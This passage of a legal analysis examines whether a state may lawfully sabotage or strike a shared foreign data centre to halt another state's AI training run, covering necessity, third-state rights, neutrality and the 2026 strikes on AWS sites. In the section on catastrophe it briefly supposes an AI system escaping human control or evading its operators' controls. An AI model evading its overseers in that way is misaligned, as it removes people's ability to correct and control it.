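The UN Human Rights Committee considers that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires a state to respect the right to life of people abroad if the state's activities affect that right in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. A state carrying out sabotage might therefore violate the right to life if it cut off records that it knew hospitals needed to treat patients. The United States denies that the Covenant applies outside a state's territory.

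Even where such obligations apply, most of the losses in the invented case would not be serious enough. Article 50 covers only "fundamental" human rights, and the Commission's commentary refers to rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency. It also cites a UN committee that distinguished in 1997 between pressing a government to comply and inflicting suffering on the most vulnerable people. Patients could die if their cancer records were unavailable for ten days, but losing a chatbot for that long would only be inconvenient.

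### Telecommunications treaties

D's ministry reaches its records over an international network, so D might also rely on telecommunications treaties. The most important is the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. It requires member states to help maintain international communications but lets them suspend services if they notify the other members. Under the constitution, members accept no responsibility to users of these services for damages.

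These provisions do not apply well to the sabotage of a data centre. They mainly concern how states manage their own networks and connections, whereas A is disabling the computers at the other end of those connections. The ITU's rule against harmful radio interference would be more relevant if A jammed a satellite link, although the treaty leaves states much freedom over military radio equipment. Other treaties protect undersea cables, which A would not touch in the invented case.

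D could still have a claim if it had a more specific agreement with A, such as a promise to keep certain government links open. Without one, telecommunications law adds little to D's complaint about interference with its government functions.

### Lost business

C's bank loses fees during the shutdown, E's operator loses rent, and the chip vendor may lose future orders. These losses, however large, do not in themselves amount to a breach of a right. The Commission illustrates this with the example of companies that go bankrupt after a trade suspension.

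The International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which Belgium brought a claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. The court held that harm to the shareholders' interests was not enough, because the disputed measures had affected the company's rights and not their own. The bank's customers and the vendor's investors would be in a similar position if they claimed for losses that reached them through someone else.

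A treaty can give a third state a right it would not otherwise have. If A had promised C in a treaty not to disrupt cross-border payment systems, C could complain that A had broken the treaty. A general political commitment would not be enough. For example, UN member states have endorsed a norm against cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, but they describe it as voluntary.

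Under the law of state responsibility, the first question is whether A broke an obligation, and the amount of harm A caused matters only after that. The result can seem unfair, because a bank might lose millions without C having any claim, while F could complain about an intrusion that cost almost nothing.

### The rights in the invented case

In the table, "firm" means that, according to most published views, A would break the right. "Disputed" means that governments or tribunals disagree, or that there is little authority either way. The entries apply to a case in which A shuts down both sites remotely and does no permanent damage.

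| Right | C: bank | D: health ministry | E: operator and chip vendor | F: second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Disputed, and weak if only one bank is affected | Disputed, but fairly strong if patients are at risk | None | Firm, although Britain disagrees |
| Diplomatic archives | None | None for health records | None | None |
| Property of its companies | None | None | Disputed for the operator; none for the vendor | Disputed if a local company owns the machines |
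| Investment treaty with A | None | None | None | None |
| Human rights | None | Disputed, for patients | None | None |
| Telecommunications treaties | None | None | None | None |
| Lost business alone | None | None | None | None |

If A burned out the chips, E would have a stronger property claim, and F's complaint would satisfy Canada's more demanding test for a violation of sovereignty. If A disabled B's project but left the other customers' services running, C and D would have nothing to complain about, and F would probably need to rely on the strict view of sovereignty held by France and the African Union.

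## Necessity and serious harm to another state's essential interests

A's countermeasure against B does not excuse breaking obligations to F, D or C, which have done A no wrong. Force majeure doesn't apply either, because A chose to act. Unless these states consent, necessity is A's best remaining excuse for breaking an obligation to them.

### Combining necessity with a countermeasure

A would need to excuse the operation as a countermeasure towards B and on grounds of necessity towards every other state whose rights it violated. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, describes a state that answers a hostile cyber operation by shutting down foreign infrastructure on which a whole region's communications depend. He thinks necessity could apply where the shutdown breaches obligations to states other than its target.

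Countermeasures and necessity are hard to plead together. A plea of necessity fails if a lawful alternative would have averted the danger, and A's right to take countermeasures gives it other lawful ways to press B, such as freezing B's assets. Necessity also requires A to prove that there was a grave danger. B's breach may justify a countermeasure, but it doesn't prove such a danger, since B could miss a reporting deadline while running a safe project.

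Necessity is likely to help A more against F than against C or D. On most views, A can violate F's sovereignty without doing F serious harm, so the plea could succeed. C may have no right at all unless the payment failures badly damage its economy, and harm that serious would probably defeat the plea. A needs no excuse towards C for slight damage. D's position is between those of F and C, because some governments think that even limited interference with a public body's data can violate sovereignty.

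### The conditions in Article 25

Article 25 says that a state may not plead necessity unless it meets several conditions:

- its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation does not itself rule out the plea;
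- the state did not contribute to the situation.

A state pleading necessity must meet all of these conditions, and the ICJ has said that the state is not the sole judge of whether it has met them.

The International Law Commission explains that a state must establish the peril objectively, and that merely fearing it might occur is not enough. Experts may disagree about how serious or how close the peril is, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes it.

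The "only way" condition is just as strict. The Commission excludes the plea if a lawful alternative exists, even a slower or more expensive one, and it counts cooperation with other states or international organisations as an alternative. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that environmental dangers justified abandoning its share of the dam works, but the ICJ was not convinced that it had no other option. In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, Lahmann (2023) reviews the later cases and concludes that tribunals have made the condition virtually impossible to meet. In *Sempra v. Argentina* (2007), for example, the tribunal reasoned that governments always have several ways to handle an economic crisis.

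Some obligations rule out a plea of necessity because states created them for emergencies. If A had promised D to keep hospital networks running during international crises, A could not cite such a crisis to justify cutting them off.

Necessity also excuses a breach only temporarily. Under the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a state must comply with its treaty obligation again as soon as the necessity ends, and it may still owe compensation under Article 27.

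### A limit on harm or a balance of interests

Lawyers can read the condition about other states' essential interests in two ways. The text looks like a fixed limit, under which necessity never excuses an act that seriously impairs such an interest. The Commission's commentary describes something closer to a balance, in which A's interest must "outweigh all other considerations" on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, not merely from A's point of view.

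Suppose the shutdown would cripple D's hospitals for ten days but would prevent a disaster a hundred times worse. A could win if the condition requires weighing the harm to D against the harm prevented, but A loses if the condition rules out any serious harm to D's essential interests, however bad the disaster would have been.

Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, argue that a state cannot plead necessity for an act that seriously impairs another state's essential interest, even if the threat to the acting state is far greater. If it is unclear whether the harm is serious, they would assume that it is. Schmitt was the general editor of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, so governments are likely to take this view seriously.

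The published positions of several governments also fit a limit better than a balance. France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, whose statements appear in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, all exclude serious harm to another state's essential or vital interests, with no exception for a greater danger. Norway's wording is closer to a balance, since it refers to setting aside obligations "of lesser weight or urgency". The Commission seems to have thought that the limit and the balance came to the same thing, because it introduces the balance with "in other words". They usually do, but they can differ when both sides stand to lose something essential, so a cautious government would satisfy both.

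The choice also affects whose losses count. Article 25 mentions only the states to which A owed the obligation and the international community. If A owed C no obligation, the losses of C's bank carry no weight under that text when A pleads necessity against F. A tribunal that weighed "all other considerations" could include them.

### What "essential" and "seriously" could mean for a cloud failure

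The Commission declined to define an essential interest, because what counts as one depends on the circumstances. The *Tallinn Manual* describes it as one of "fundamental and great importance" to the state concerned. The Netherlands gives the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as examples. Schaller points to a 2014 paper in which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States agreed to treat communications, energy, health care, transport and water as critical infrastructure. Some of the five added banking and government facilities.

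A government can't make something an essential interest just by calling it critical. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a port, which may be essential for a country that imports its food and fuel by sea but not for one that brings them in by road. Similarly, a data centre could be essential to a state whose ministries and banks run on it, but not to a neighbour with working copies of its systems elsewhere.

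Governments made most of these statements to explain which of their own interests they might protect by pleading necessity. But Article 25 also uses the phrase "essential interest" for the interests of the affected state. If A has publicly said that its own hospitals are an essential interest, it would find it hard to deny that D's hospitals are one too.

There is less guidance on "seriously". The *Tallinn Manual* comes closest, in its discussion of when a peril is "grave". It requires a threat that would destroy the interest or leave it "largely dysfunctional", and it excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. A would like to apply the same test to the harm it causes, since D's health system might struggle for ten days without becoming largely dysfunctional. D could answer that Article 25 uses "grave" for the peril but "seriously" for the impairment, and that serious harm may be less than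 grave harm. Germany's position might also help D, because it accepts a lower threshold of gravity where the interest matters more to the basic functioning of the state, and health care matters a great deal.

A day without food delivery would clearly fail all of these tests. Customers can cook or go to a shop, and the delivery company's losses are not an essential interest of its home state.

Ten days without bank payments is a harder case. The Netherlands considers banking an essential interest, but this outage affects only one bank. As with C's complaint about sovereignty, much depends on the bank's share of the country's payments. If that share is large, a ten-day outage could include a payday and leave people unable to buy food or pay rent. An outage of one afternoon would do much less damage.

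Patient records give D the strongest case, since people could die before the ministry recovers the records. Permanent loss would be worse, because the records would still be gone after the emergency ended and A went back to respecting D's data. The content of the records also matters, since losing a hospital's ten-year-old parking invoices would not seriously impair an essential interest.

F would probably have to show some harm beyond the intrusion itself, for instance that its own clinics or payment systems ran at the site. F might argue that its territorial integrity is an essential interest, which any intrusion seriously impairs. But that argument would make the plea of necessity useless for almost every operation on foreign territory, and it conflicts with Norway's position that necessity can excuse a violation of an uninvolved state's sovereignty.

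A may not know that D's records are on the campus. The Commission allows for uncertainty about the peril, but it doesn't say whether a state can be excused for harm it could not have discovered. A could argue that a "reasonable assessment" of competing interests must depend on what it was able to know. This argument has some force if A looked carefully and found nothing, but very little if A knew that the operator rented out half the campus and A didn't try to find out who the customers were.

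### Whether many small losses add up

A large cloud failure can cause modest losses in dozens of countries without seriously impairing an essential interest of any one of them. Article 25 protects the essential interests of each state to which A owed an obligation and doesn't provide for adding these losses together, so A could argue that minor disruptions in forty states don't amount to serious impairment.

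Adding up the harm to different customers makes more sense when they are all in one country. If the campus hosts the systems of C's largest bank and main wholesaler, along with C's ambulance dispatch software, C could reasonably describe the combined effect as a single serious harm to its economy and public safety. A would be wrong to assess each customer separately when a single act disabled them all.

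Third states and customers harmed across several countries would have to rely on the interests of the "international community as a whole". That phrase means more than a large number of states. The International Law Commission notes that treaties on hostage-taking, terrorist bombings and the safety of shipping use it, which suggests that it refers to interests states share. A working internet or a stable global payments system would plausibly qualify. The loss of many unrelated company websites would be a less convincing example, even if total losses reached billions of dollars, as they did after NotPetya.

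If the condition requires weighing competing interests, small losses matter more. The Commission's commentary refers to those interests "whether these are individual or collective", so a tribunal could weigh the combined losses against the danger that A was trying to prevent. It would still have to decide how to compare a billion small inconveniences with one grave threat, and the commentary gives no method for this.

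### The argument from catastrophe

A's best case for sabotage is that no outage could be as bad as the disaster it prevents. The argument has four premises:

1. B's project will cause a catastrophe if it continues, perhaps because B will lose control of the system.
2. Preventing the catastrophe is an essential interest of A, and of every other state.
3. Disabling the two sites is the only way to prevent it.
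4. The outage will harm the outsiders far less than the catastrophe would.

If all four premises are true, A's interest outweighs the others and A should be excused towards C, D and F. The comparison in the fourth premise is easy to accept because the outsiders would also suffer in the catastrophe. D, for example, would be worse off if its hospitals were destroyed than if they lost their records. But if Article 25 sets a limit, A isn't excused once it has seriously impaired D's health care, however the interests compare.

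A could reply that it hasn't impaired D's interest, because D would have been worse off without the sabotage. But A alone would be deciding, based on its own forecast, that D should bear the harm, and any state confident enough in its predictions could make the same argument. D could also point out that the text concerns the act's effect on D's interest, not whether D is better off overall.

The *Torrey Canyon* incident of 1967 is the most favourable precedent for A. The Liberian tanker ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and its oil began drifting towards the English coast. After other attempts to contain the spill failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. However, the ship was already wrecked and everyone could see the oil, whereas A would be shutting down working services to prevent something other governments might not believe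 would happen.

Whether every state shares A's interest also depends on what A fears. An AI system that escaped human control could endanger everyone, but if A's real concern is that B will become militarily dominant, D may be B's ally and see no danger. The sabotage that Corn and Jensen discussed for the Lieber Institute had an even narrower aim, to keep the United States ahead of China in technology. Falling behind a competitor would be hard to describe as a grave and imminent peril without evidence of what the competitor was about to do.

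#### Uncertainty about the danger

A catastrophe from AI could be an "imminent" peril even though it might be years away. In the Danube case, the ICJ said that a distant peril can be imminent if its occurrence is already "certain and inevitable". The *Tallinn Manual* would also let a state act early if it was about to lose its last chance to prevent the harm. A could use this reasoning if B's training run was due to finish next week and B could then copy the model to places that A couldn't reach.

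Both points help A argue that the harm need not be close in time, but they don't help much if the harm is uncertain. The ICJ relaxed the timing requirement only where the harm was certain, and the experts' example involved reliable intelligence that a group was going to launch an attack. Predictions about what a new AI model will do are rarely that firm, and informed people disagree about them.

The Commission's commentary excludes a peril that is "merely apprehended or contingent", and it contains no rule that a bigger disaster needs less proof. A might answer that a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves more weight than a certain but minor outage. That is a sensible way to think about risk, but the Commission doesn't describe the plea that way. General arguments about superintelligence would therefore probably not be enough. A would have a much stronger case with specific evidence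 about B's system, such as test results showing that it had already evaded its operators' controls.

#### Cheaper and less harmful means

A would also have to explain why it couldn't have asked F to close the second site. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought a state can't plead necessity while another state is willing and able to help by lawful means. A minority thought the threatened state only has to consider its own capabilities. Lahmann would normally expect a state to notify the country where the threat originates before interfering with systems there, unless this would be futile or make things worse. A's best excuse for not telling F is that F might warn B.

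Arimatsu and Schmitt infer that if several unlawful measures are about equally likely to work, the state must choose the one that does least harm to others. For A, as with proportionality, this favours disabling the project's account over cutting the power. They add that the measure needs more than "some prospect of success", though it needn't be certain to work.

In the invented case, a ten-day shutdown would only delay the training run, because B's engineers could then restart it from a saved copy. A would have to show what the delay was for, perhaps to allow an emergency inspection or a meeting of the UN Security Council. A longer shutdown would be more likely to prevent the catastrophe, but it would also be more likely to do serious harm to C and D, which would make it harder for A to meet the other condition for necessity.

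Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, whose work Lahmann discusses, argue that tribunals apply the "only way" condition too harshly. Complex crises need several measures at once, they say, so no single measure can ever be the only way. They also criticise tribunals for judging governments with hindsight. Lahmann thinks the first criticism matters less for cyber incidents, which usually have one source that a state can shut off. An international race to build AI looks more like an economic crisis because it involves many companies and sites, so A could present the shutdown as one part of a wider plan. A would still need a tribunal willing to depart from the usual approach.

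Lahmann suggests that a state which planned a series of steps in advance, and tried the milder ones first, should get the benefit of the doubt if it turns out that a less intrusive step would have been enough. He has cyberattacks in mind, but the idea would also suit AI, so preparing in this way could help A.

#### An acting state that joined the race

Article 25 bars a plea of necessity if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". A may have helped to create the danger, for example if its government spent years funding its own rush towards superintelligence and B cut back on safety testing to keep up. The ICJ applied an earlier version of this rule against Hungary, which had helped to bring about the situation it complained of.

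The International Law Commission limits the bar to contributions that are "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Having an AI industry would probably not count as such a contribution, because otherwise few technologically advanced states could ever plead necessity. The case against A would be much stronger if A had sold B the chips, rejected B's offer of a mutual limit on training, or publicly threatened to use superintelligence against B.

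A would reply that B itself decided to skip the safety tests. It could also argue that the bar requires fault, and that it had done nothing wrong by competing. Paddeu and Waibel favour a fault requirement, according to Lahmann, but the Commission's commentary doesn't mention one and investment tribunals have disagreed. Under the ordinary rules on attribution, some actions of A's private AI companies might not count as A's contribution, although A's subsidies to them would.

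The *Tallinn Manual* experts considered that a state doesn't lose the right to plead necessity merely because it failed to protect its own networks. By analogy, A might argue that its failure to regulate its own AI companies shouldn't count against it. Lahmann doubts the experts' conclusion, because governments have repeatedly agreed that states should take basic precautions. Even if the experts are right, the analogy wouldn't help A if it funded the AI race, because it would then have done more than fail to prevent it.

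The contribution bar could have an awkward result if the danger is real. The states most able to sabotage a frontier AI project are likely to be running one themselves, so the bar is most likely to affect them. A state that never ran such a project would have a stronger plea of necessity, but it might lack the means to act. A could still act to prevent the catastrophe, but the bar would make it responsible to the outsiders for the harm.

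### What governments say about necessity in cyber operations

CCDCOE's collection contains eight national positions on necessity, published between 2019 and 2024. Seven accept that the plea can apply to cyber operations, and Switzerland accepts that it may. Sweden adds that it will "only rarely" be available. Costa Rica, which is not among the eight, also lists necessity as an excuse that applies to cyber operations but does not explain the conditions.

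Norway is the only one of the eight to give an example about an uninvolved country. If attackers use infrastructure there for an unlawful cyber operation, Norway considers that the victim may sometimes disrupt the operation, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. This is the best support any government gives A for its action in F. The example doesn't match perfectly, because B is using the site in F to train a model, not to attack anyone. But Norway accepts that the peril need not be "cyber in nature", so A could try to extend the example.

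The Czech Republic's 2024 position, the most recent of the eight, allows a state to plead necessity before it has worked out the total potential damage, and the damage need not be physical. Germany and the Netherlands had taken similar views. This approach makes it easier for A to rely on a threat that is hard to measure. It also helps the outsiders, because D could hardly be required to show physical damage if A doesn't have to.

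None of the eight discusses a shared data centre or a state that pleads necessity towards one country while taking countermeasures against another. France says its measures would remain peaceful, while the *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed about whether necessity could ever justify force.

The manual's Rule 26 is easy to misread because it doesn't mention harm to other states. It allows a state to plead necessity when its action is the sole means of protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The manual's commentary adds that the action must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and calls this a "key limitation". For C, D and F, this is the most important part, and a government that quoted the rule alone would leave it out.

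### Doubts about the plea

Some scholars question whether Article 25 reflects customary law. Sloane objects in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* that the ICJ and the Commission each relied on the other. In 1997 the ICJ endorsed the Commission's draft article without examining state practice. The Commission then cited that judgment to support the final version, and the ICJ later applied that version as custom.

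Schaller accepts that customary international law includes a plea of necessity, but he doubts that it includes the protection for other states' essential interests. In the older cases, governments argued about their own survival and hardly considered the other state's interests. Portugal, for instance, took British subjects' property in 1832 to supply its troops. Britain's legal advisers accepted that a state could do this if its safety absolutely required it, and nobody weighed Portugal's interests against Britain's. As of 2017, Schaller knew of no state that had pleaded necessity to justify its response to a cyber incident.

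His historical point is good, but the 1997 judgment is harder to set aside. The ICJ listed the conditions for necessity, including that the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and said that "those conditions reflect customary international law". A would have to persuade a tribunal that the ICJ was wrong. It is even less likely to succeed now that governments have included the condition in their own positions.

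These doubts could weaken either side's case. A has more freedom to harm D if custom doesn't protect other states' essential interests, but it has no excuse towards D or F if custom doesn't include the plea of necessity at all. Britain warned during the drafting that necessity would be open to "very serious abuse", and some scholars objected that it would favour powerful states.

Sloane's deeper concern is who makes the decision. In domestic law, a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm can expect a court to examine the choice, but international courts usually have no power over a state that hasn't accepted their jurisdiction. A would decide for itself that the danger was real and that D's hospitals could cope, and D might never be able to challenge that decision in court.

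## When the sabotage is an armed attack or part of a war

In the invented case, both sites work again after ten days. If State A's malware instead overheated the chips until they failed, or if A sent drones, the operation might count as a use of force. A would then lose both of its earlier excuses, countermeasures and necessity. Countermeasures can't involve force, and the International Law Commission explains in its commentary that Article 25, on necessity, is not meant to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, particularly the rules on the use of force.

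State A could still plead self-defence, but that requires an armed attack or, in many governments' view, an imminent one. Corn and Jensen thought AI development was extremely unlikely to qualify. A state that bombed a data centre only to stop a training run would probably have no legal excuse towards any state, and would owe full reparation to every state whose rights it violated. The exceptions are narrow. The UN Security Council could authorise the strike, or State F could consent to a strike on its own territory. F's consent would not excuse A towards State D.

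### When damage to chips counts as force

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force without defining it. The *Tallinn Manual* and many governments compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional attack. By that test, Stuxnet was probably a use of force, because it physically damaged centrifuges. Malware that burned out thousands of B's chips probably would be too.

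A ten-day shutdown that damages nothing is much less likely to qualify. France and the Netherlands said in 2019 that they could not rule out treating a cyber operation as force even if it did no physical damage. But the Dutch government was thinking of very serious financial or economic effects, which the loss of one campus for ten days would rarely cause.

The hardest cases fall between these two. If A corrupts the chips' built-in software so that they never start again, the owner has to buy new ones even though nothing has burned. In discussing what counts as an attack in wartime, most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts treated a loss of function as damage if repairing it meant replacing physical parts. By the same reasoning, there is a strong case that permanently disabling chips is a use of force. Erasing B's half-trained model is less clearly a use of force because it leaves the hardware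 intact, even though it could cost B more than the chips are worth.

F could respond with force to A's strike on its territory only if the strike was an armed attack. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ reserved that term for the gravest forms of force, although the United States maintains that any unlawful force can justify self-defence.

State E, whose company operates the campus, is unlikely to have that right. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the ICJ held that an attack on an American-owned tanker was not in itself an attack on the United States, because the ship did not fly the American flag. Destroying a company's machines in another country is similar.

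### What self-defence excuses

Suppose B has attacked A, and A strikes the campus in response. Under Article 21, a lawful measure of self-defence is not wrongful. The Commission explains that self-defence can also excuse A for breaking other obligations connected with B's attack, such as a trade treaty with B. Self-defence does not excuse breaches of the law of armed conflict, which governs how the two sides fight, or of human rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency.

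All of this concerns A's relations with B. C, D, E and F have not attacked anyone, and the Commission's commentary "leaves open all issues" about how self-defence affects third states. A could argue that if its strike on B is lawful, D must accept the incidental harm to its records. D could answer that B's attack gave A a right to use force only against B. The Commission did not choose between these arguments but pointed to the law of neutrality, which the ICJ said in 1996 applies to every international armed conflict, whatever weapons the parties use.

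### A data centre in a neutral state

A neutral state is one that stays out of an armed conflict between other states. Under the Fifth Hague Convention of 1907, neutral territory is inviolable, so A may not normally attack the site in F just because B rents chips there. Attacking neutral territory by mistake is not necessarily excused. German airmen bombed the Swiss town of La Chaux-de-Fonds in 1915, and a French airman bombed Porrentruy, also in neutral Switzerland, in 1917. Both incidents were attributed to negligence, and each government promised to punish the airmen responsible and pay for the damage.

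F has duties in return under the same convention. It must not let B build a military communications station on its territory, but it need not stop B from using telegraph and telephone lines that private companies run there, as long as it treats both sides alike. By analogy, F could probably let a local company rent ordinary cloud services to B's government, but might have to close a cluster that served only B's army. The analogy is uncertain because the governments that wrote the convention were thinking about messages, whereas a data centre can also be used to analyse intelligence and help choose targets.

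Many lawyers accept that A could take limited action itself if F failed to stop a serious breach of neutrality by B. UNIDIR warns that armies' use of the cloud could spread a war, because the data centres they depend on may be in neutral countries far from the fighting.

A strike on F may also make F a party to the war. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt conclude that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain started an armed conflict with each of them. The law of armed conflict therefore applied to the strikes on AWS, regardless of who was to blame for the war.

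### Whether a data centre is a military objective

Under the law of armed conflict, a state may attack only military objectives, and any other object is civilian. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

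According to Just Security, the first test is fairly easy to meet. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs AI for planning operations would pass, while one that only held personnel files on park rangers would not. The second test is harder to meet because the advantage can't be hypothetical. An attack can still offer a definite advantage if backup copies exist elsewhere, but the advantage is smaller, so it can justify less harm to civilians.

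Whether a building is a lawful target depends on how that particular building is used, so its owner's military contracts are not enough to make it one. According to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, Iran's Tasnim news agency named around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies in March 2026, and claimed that American companies that had supplied technology to Israel's military were legitimate targets. On Just Security's analysis, that claim fails for any site that was not itself serving the military or about to do so.

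The same analysis limits when a state can lawfully attack an AI project to stop it. According to Just Security, a data centre is not a military objective merely because it trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere. A site can qualify through its intended future use, but the attacker must be almost certain of that use. A could lawfully target the campus if B's army was running the national model there to plan attacks. If B was still training a general-purpose model and A merely feared what B might do with it, A would have trouble showing a definite military advantage. That fear is the main motive for sabotage in the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

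### The rule on doubt

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking. If doubt remains, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the object as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Just Security points out that the law does not allow a state to bomb a building to find out what it is used for.

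Military use of the AWS sites remains unproven. The US Defense Department requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Department premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use in the Gulf more likely involved running AI, which benefits from nearby computers, than storing data. They do not reach a final verdict on the strikes, because too little is known about how the sites were used and what Iran knew.

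Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are more critical and consider Iran's strikes likely war crimes, because nothing indicated that the data centres were supporting military AI or were going to. They may be right, but a lack of public evidence does not establish what Iran's commanders knew when they ordered the strikes. Moffet and Travers found too little information to say whether the American and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran were war crimes. SMEX mentions reports that one of these data centres had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which could make it a clearer military target.

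The rule on doubt is hard to apply to cloud data centres because outsiders can rarely tell what a building is processing. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, rejects treating every shared data centre as civilian, because that would ignore real military use. Buzatu also rejects treating every one with some military use as a target, because that would undermine the presumption that protects civilians.

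### Whether civilian servers count

If B's army does use the campus, the campus is a military objective, but A still must not attack it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. These rules protect civilians of every nationality, so D's patients have the same protection as B's.

Just Security describes two views of how to apply these rules to a building that soldiers and civilians share. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside does not count as civilian harm. On the other view, which the ICRC supports, the attacker must count damage to any servers it can identify as purely civilian, and must spare them if feasible.

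Applied to a strike on a shared building on the campus, the two views give these results:

| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian servers in the building | Does not count | Counts if A can identify them |
| Civilian data on those servers | Does not count | Disputed |
| Deaths of patients whose records are lost | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
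| Customers unable to use a bank's app | Does not count as mere inconvenience | Does not count as mere inconvenience |
| Fire damage to civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |

The bank in C therefore gets little protection on either view, unless the payment failures cause physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a more serious loss of function can count without physical consequences. On the American view, E's operator could lose half a building's worth of civilian servers and the loss would not affect the calculation.

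An attacker has to consider only the effects it can foresee, and the secrecy of cloud companies makes many of them hard to foresee. If A can't tell that D's ministry uses the campus, it may not have to consider D's patients. But the same secrecy also helps civilians, because A must treat the building as civilian if it doubts whether the building is a target.

On the ICRC's view, A would also have to cut off the army's access with a cyber operation or disable only the army's servers, where feasible, rather than bomb the building. On the American view, sparing the other tenants' servers would not be a reason to choose the cyber operation, though protecting people and neighbouring buildings might be.

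Moffet and Travers argue that the tenants' servers can make the attack unlawful even before anyone weighs the harm. A bomb can't hit only the military servers in a shared hall, so they think bombing the hall may be indiscriminate. They add that software in data centres may control water supplies and desalination plants, and that the law specially protects objects civilians need to survive.

Their first argument goes further than the prevailing view, under which military use of part of an object makes the whole object a lawful target. If that view is correct, the tenants must rely on the rules on proportionality and precautions. The argument about water is stronger where an attacker knows that people depend on a site for drinking water, because the resulting illness or deaths would count under either view.

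SMEX says that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. This is better understood as a proposal for what the law should be, because SMEX also urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets, which implies that their protection depends on how people use them.

### Whether armies must use separate data centres

States at war must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks. Just Security suggests three ways to apply this duty to cloud computing. An army could avoid data centres that serve civilians, or keep its work in physically separate facilities. If neither is feasible, it could at least avoid sharing data centres with hospitals and banks.

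South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and Just Security reports that a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that commercial providers offer computing power it could not otherwise obtain. This argument has some legal weight because the duty extends only to what is feasible, which depends partly on military needs.

The law does not yet clearly require states to physically separate military and civilian uses of a data centre in every case. Moffet and Travers think states must do so, and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. Buzatu recommends separation as far as feasible and otherwise strict divisions within the shared system, though software divisions would do little to protect customers if the data centre were bombed. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions include strict physical separation.

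Even if B broke this duty by putting its army's work on the shared campus, A would still have to follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. The duty also does not require B to move a purely civilian AI project away from the campus's other tenants, however much A fears the project.

### Compensation for the cables cut in 1898

If an attack in wartime is lawful, outsiders may have to bear their own losses. The best-known authority on communications networks comes from the Spanish-American War, when the US Navy cut telegraph cables belonging to two British companies. Britain later claimed the repair costs from the United States, and an arbitral tribunal rejected both claims on 9 November 1923.

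The United Nations' *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd. v. United States* (1923) reproduces the award on the cables at Manila, in the Spanish-ruled Philippines. On 1 May 1898 Commodore George Dewey defeated the Spanish fleet at Manila and proposed that both sides use the cable to Hong Kong. The Spanish refused, and Dewey had it cut the next morning. The company then sealed the Hong Kong end on Spain's orders, although Hong Kong was neutral territory. Later that month the Americans cut a second cable, from Manila to Capiz. Britain claimed about £912.

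Britain admitted that cutting the cables was a proper military measure and that no existing rule required the United States to pay. It argued that fairness required payment anyway, especially since the United States had compensated a French cable company. It also asked the tribunal to create a rule if none existed.

The tribunal replied that a state at war has the right to cut off its enemy's communications across the sea and owes no compensation for doing so. It distinguished this from requisition, where a state may take private property only if it pays. It also found that the company had operated as a Spanish public service, since Spain supervised the cables, housed the stations in government offices and could stop messages. The company had accepted the risk in return for a partial monopoly and tax exemptions. The tribunal refused to make new law, and it saw nothing unfair in paying the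 French company but not the British one, because the French company's cables had served the American forces.

The second claim concerned cables around Cuba that the navy cut in May and July 1898, and a cable house that it destroyed under heavy fire. Britain asked for about £8,175. According to the award, in the same United Nations collection, this company had even closer ties to the Spanish military. It had to carry official messages free, and Spain had ordered that some of its newer cables connect strategic points on the island. The tribunal held that if anyone owed the company compensation, it was Spain.

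### What the cable awards mean for cloud companies

Abuwasel calls the cloud "the modern telegraph cable" and concludes from the Cuban award that private claims against the states that fought in 2026 are highly unlikely to succeed. One passage in the Manila award supports him. The tribunal reasoned that if a state could destroy ordinary private property out of military necessity without paying compensation, it could certainly do the same to an enemy public service. On a broad reading, that reasoning would leave a foreign customer with no claim, even one with no connection to the enemy's army.

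But both awards rest on Britain's acceptance that the cable cutting was lawful, and nobody has accepted that the strikes on AWS were. If Iran hit civilian objects or caused excessive harm to civilians, it broke the law of armed conflict. The Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 requires a state that violates the rules of land warfare to pay compensation where the case demands it, and the cable awards do not settle a claim of that kind.

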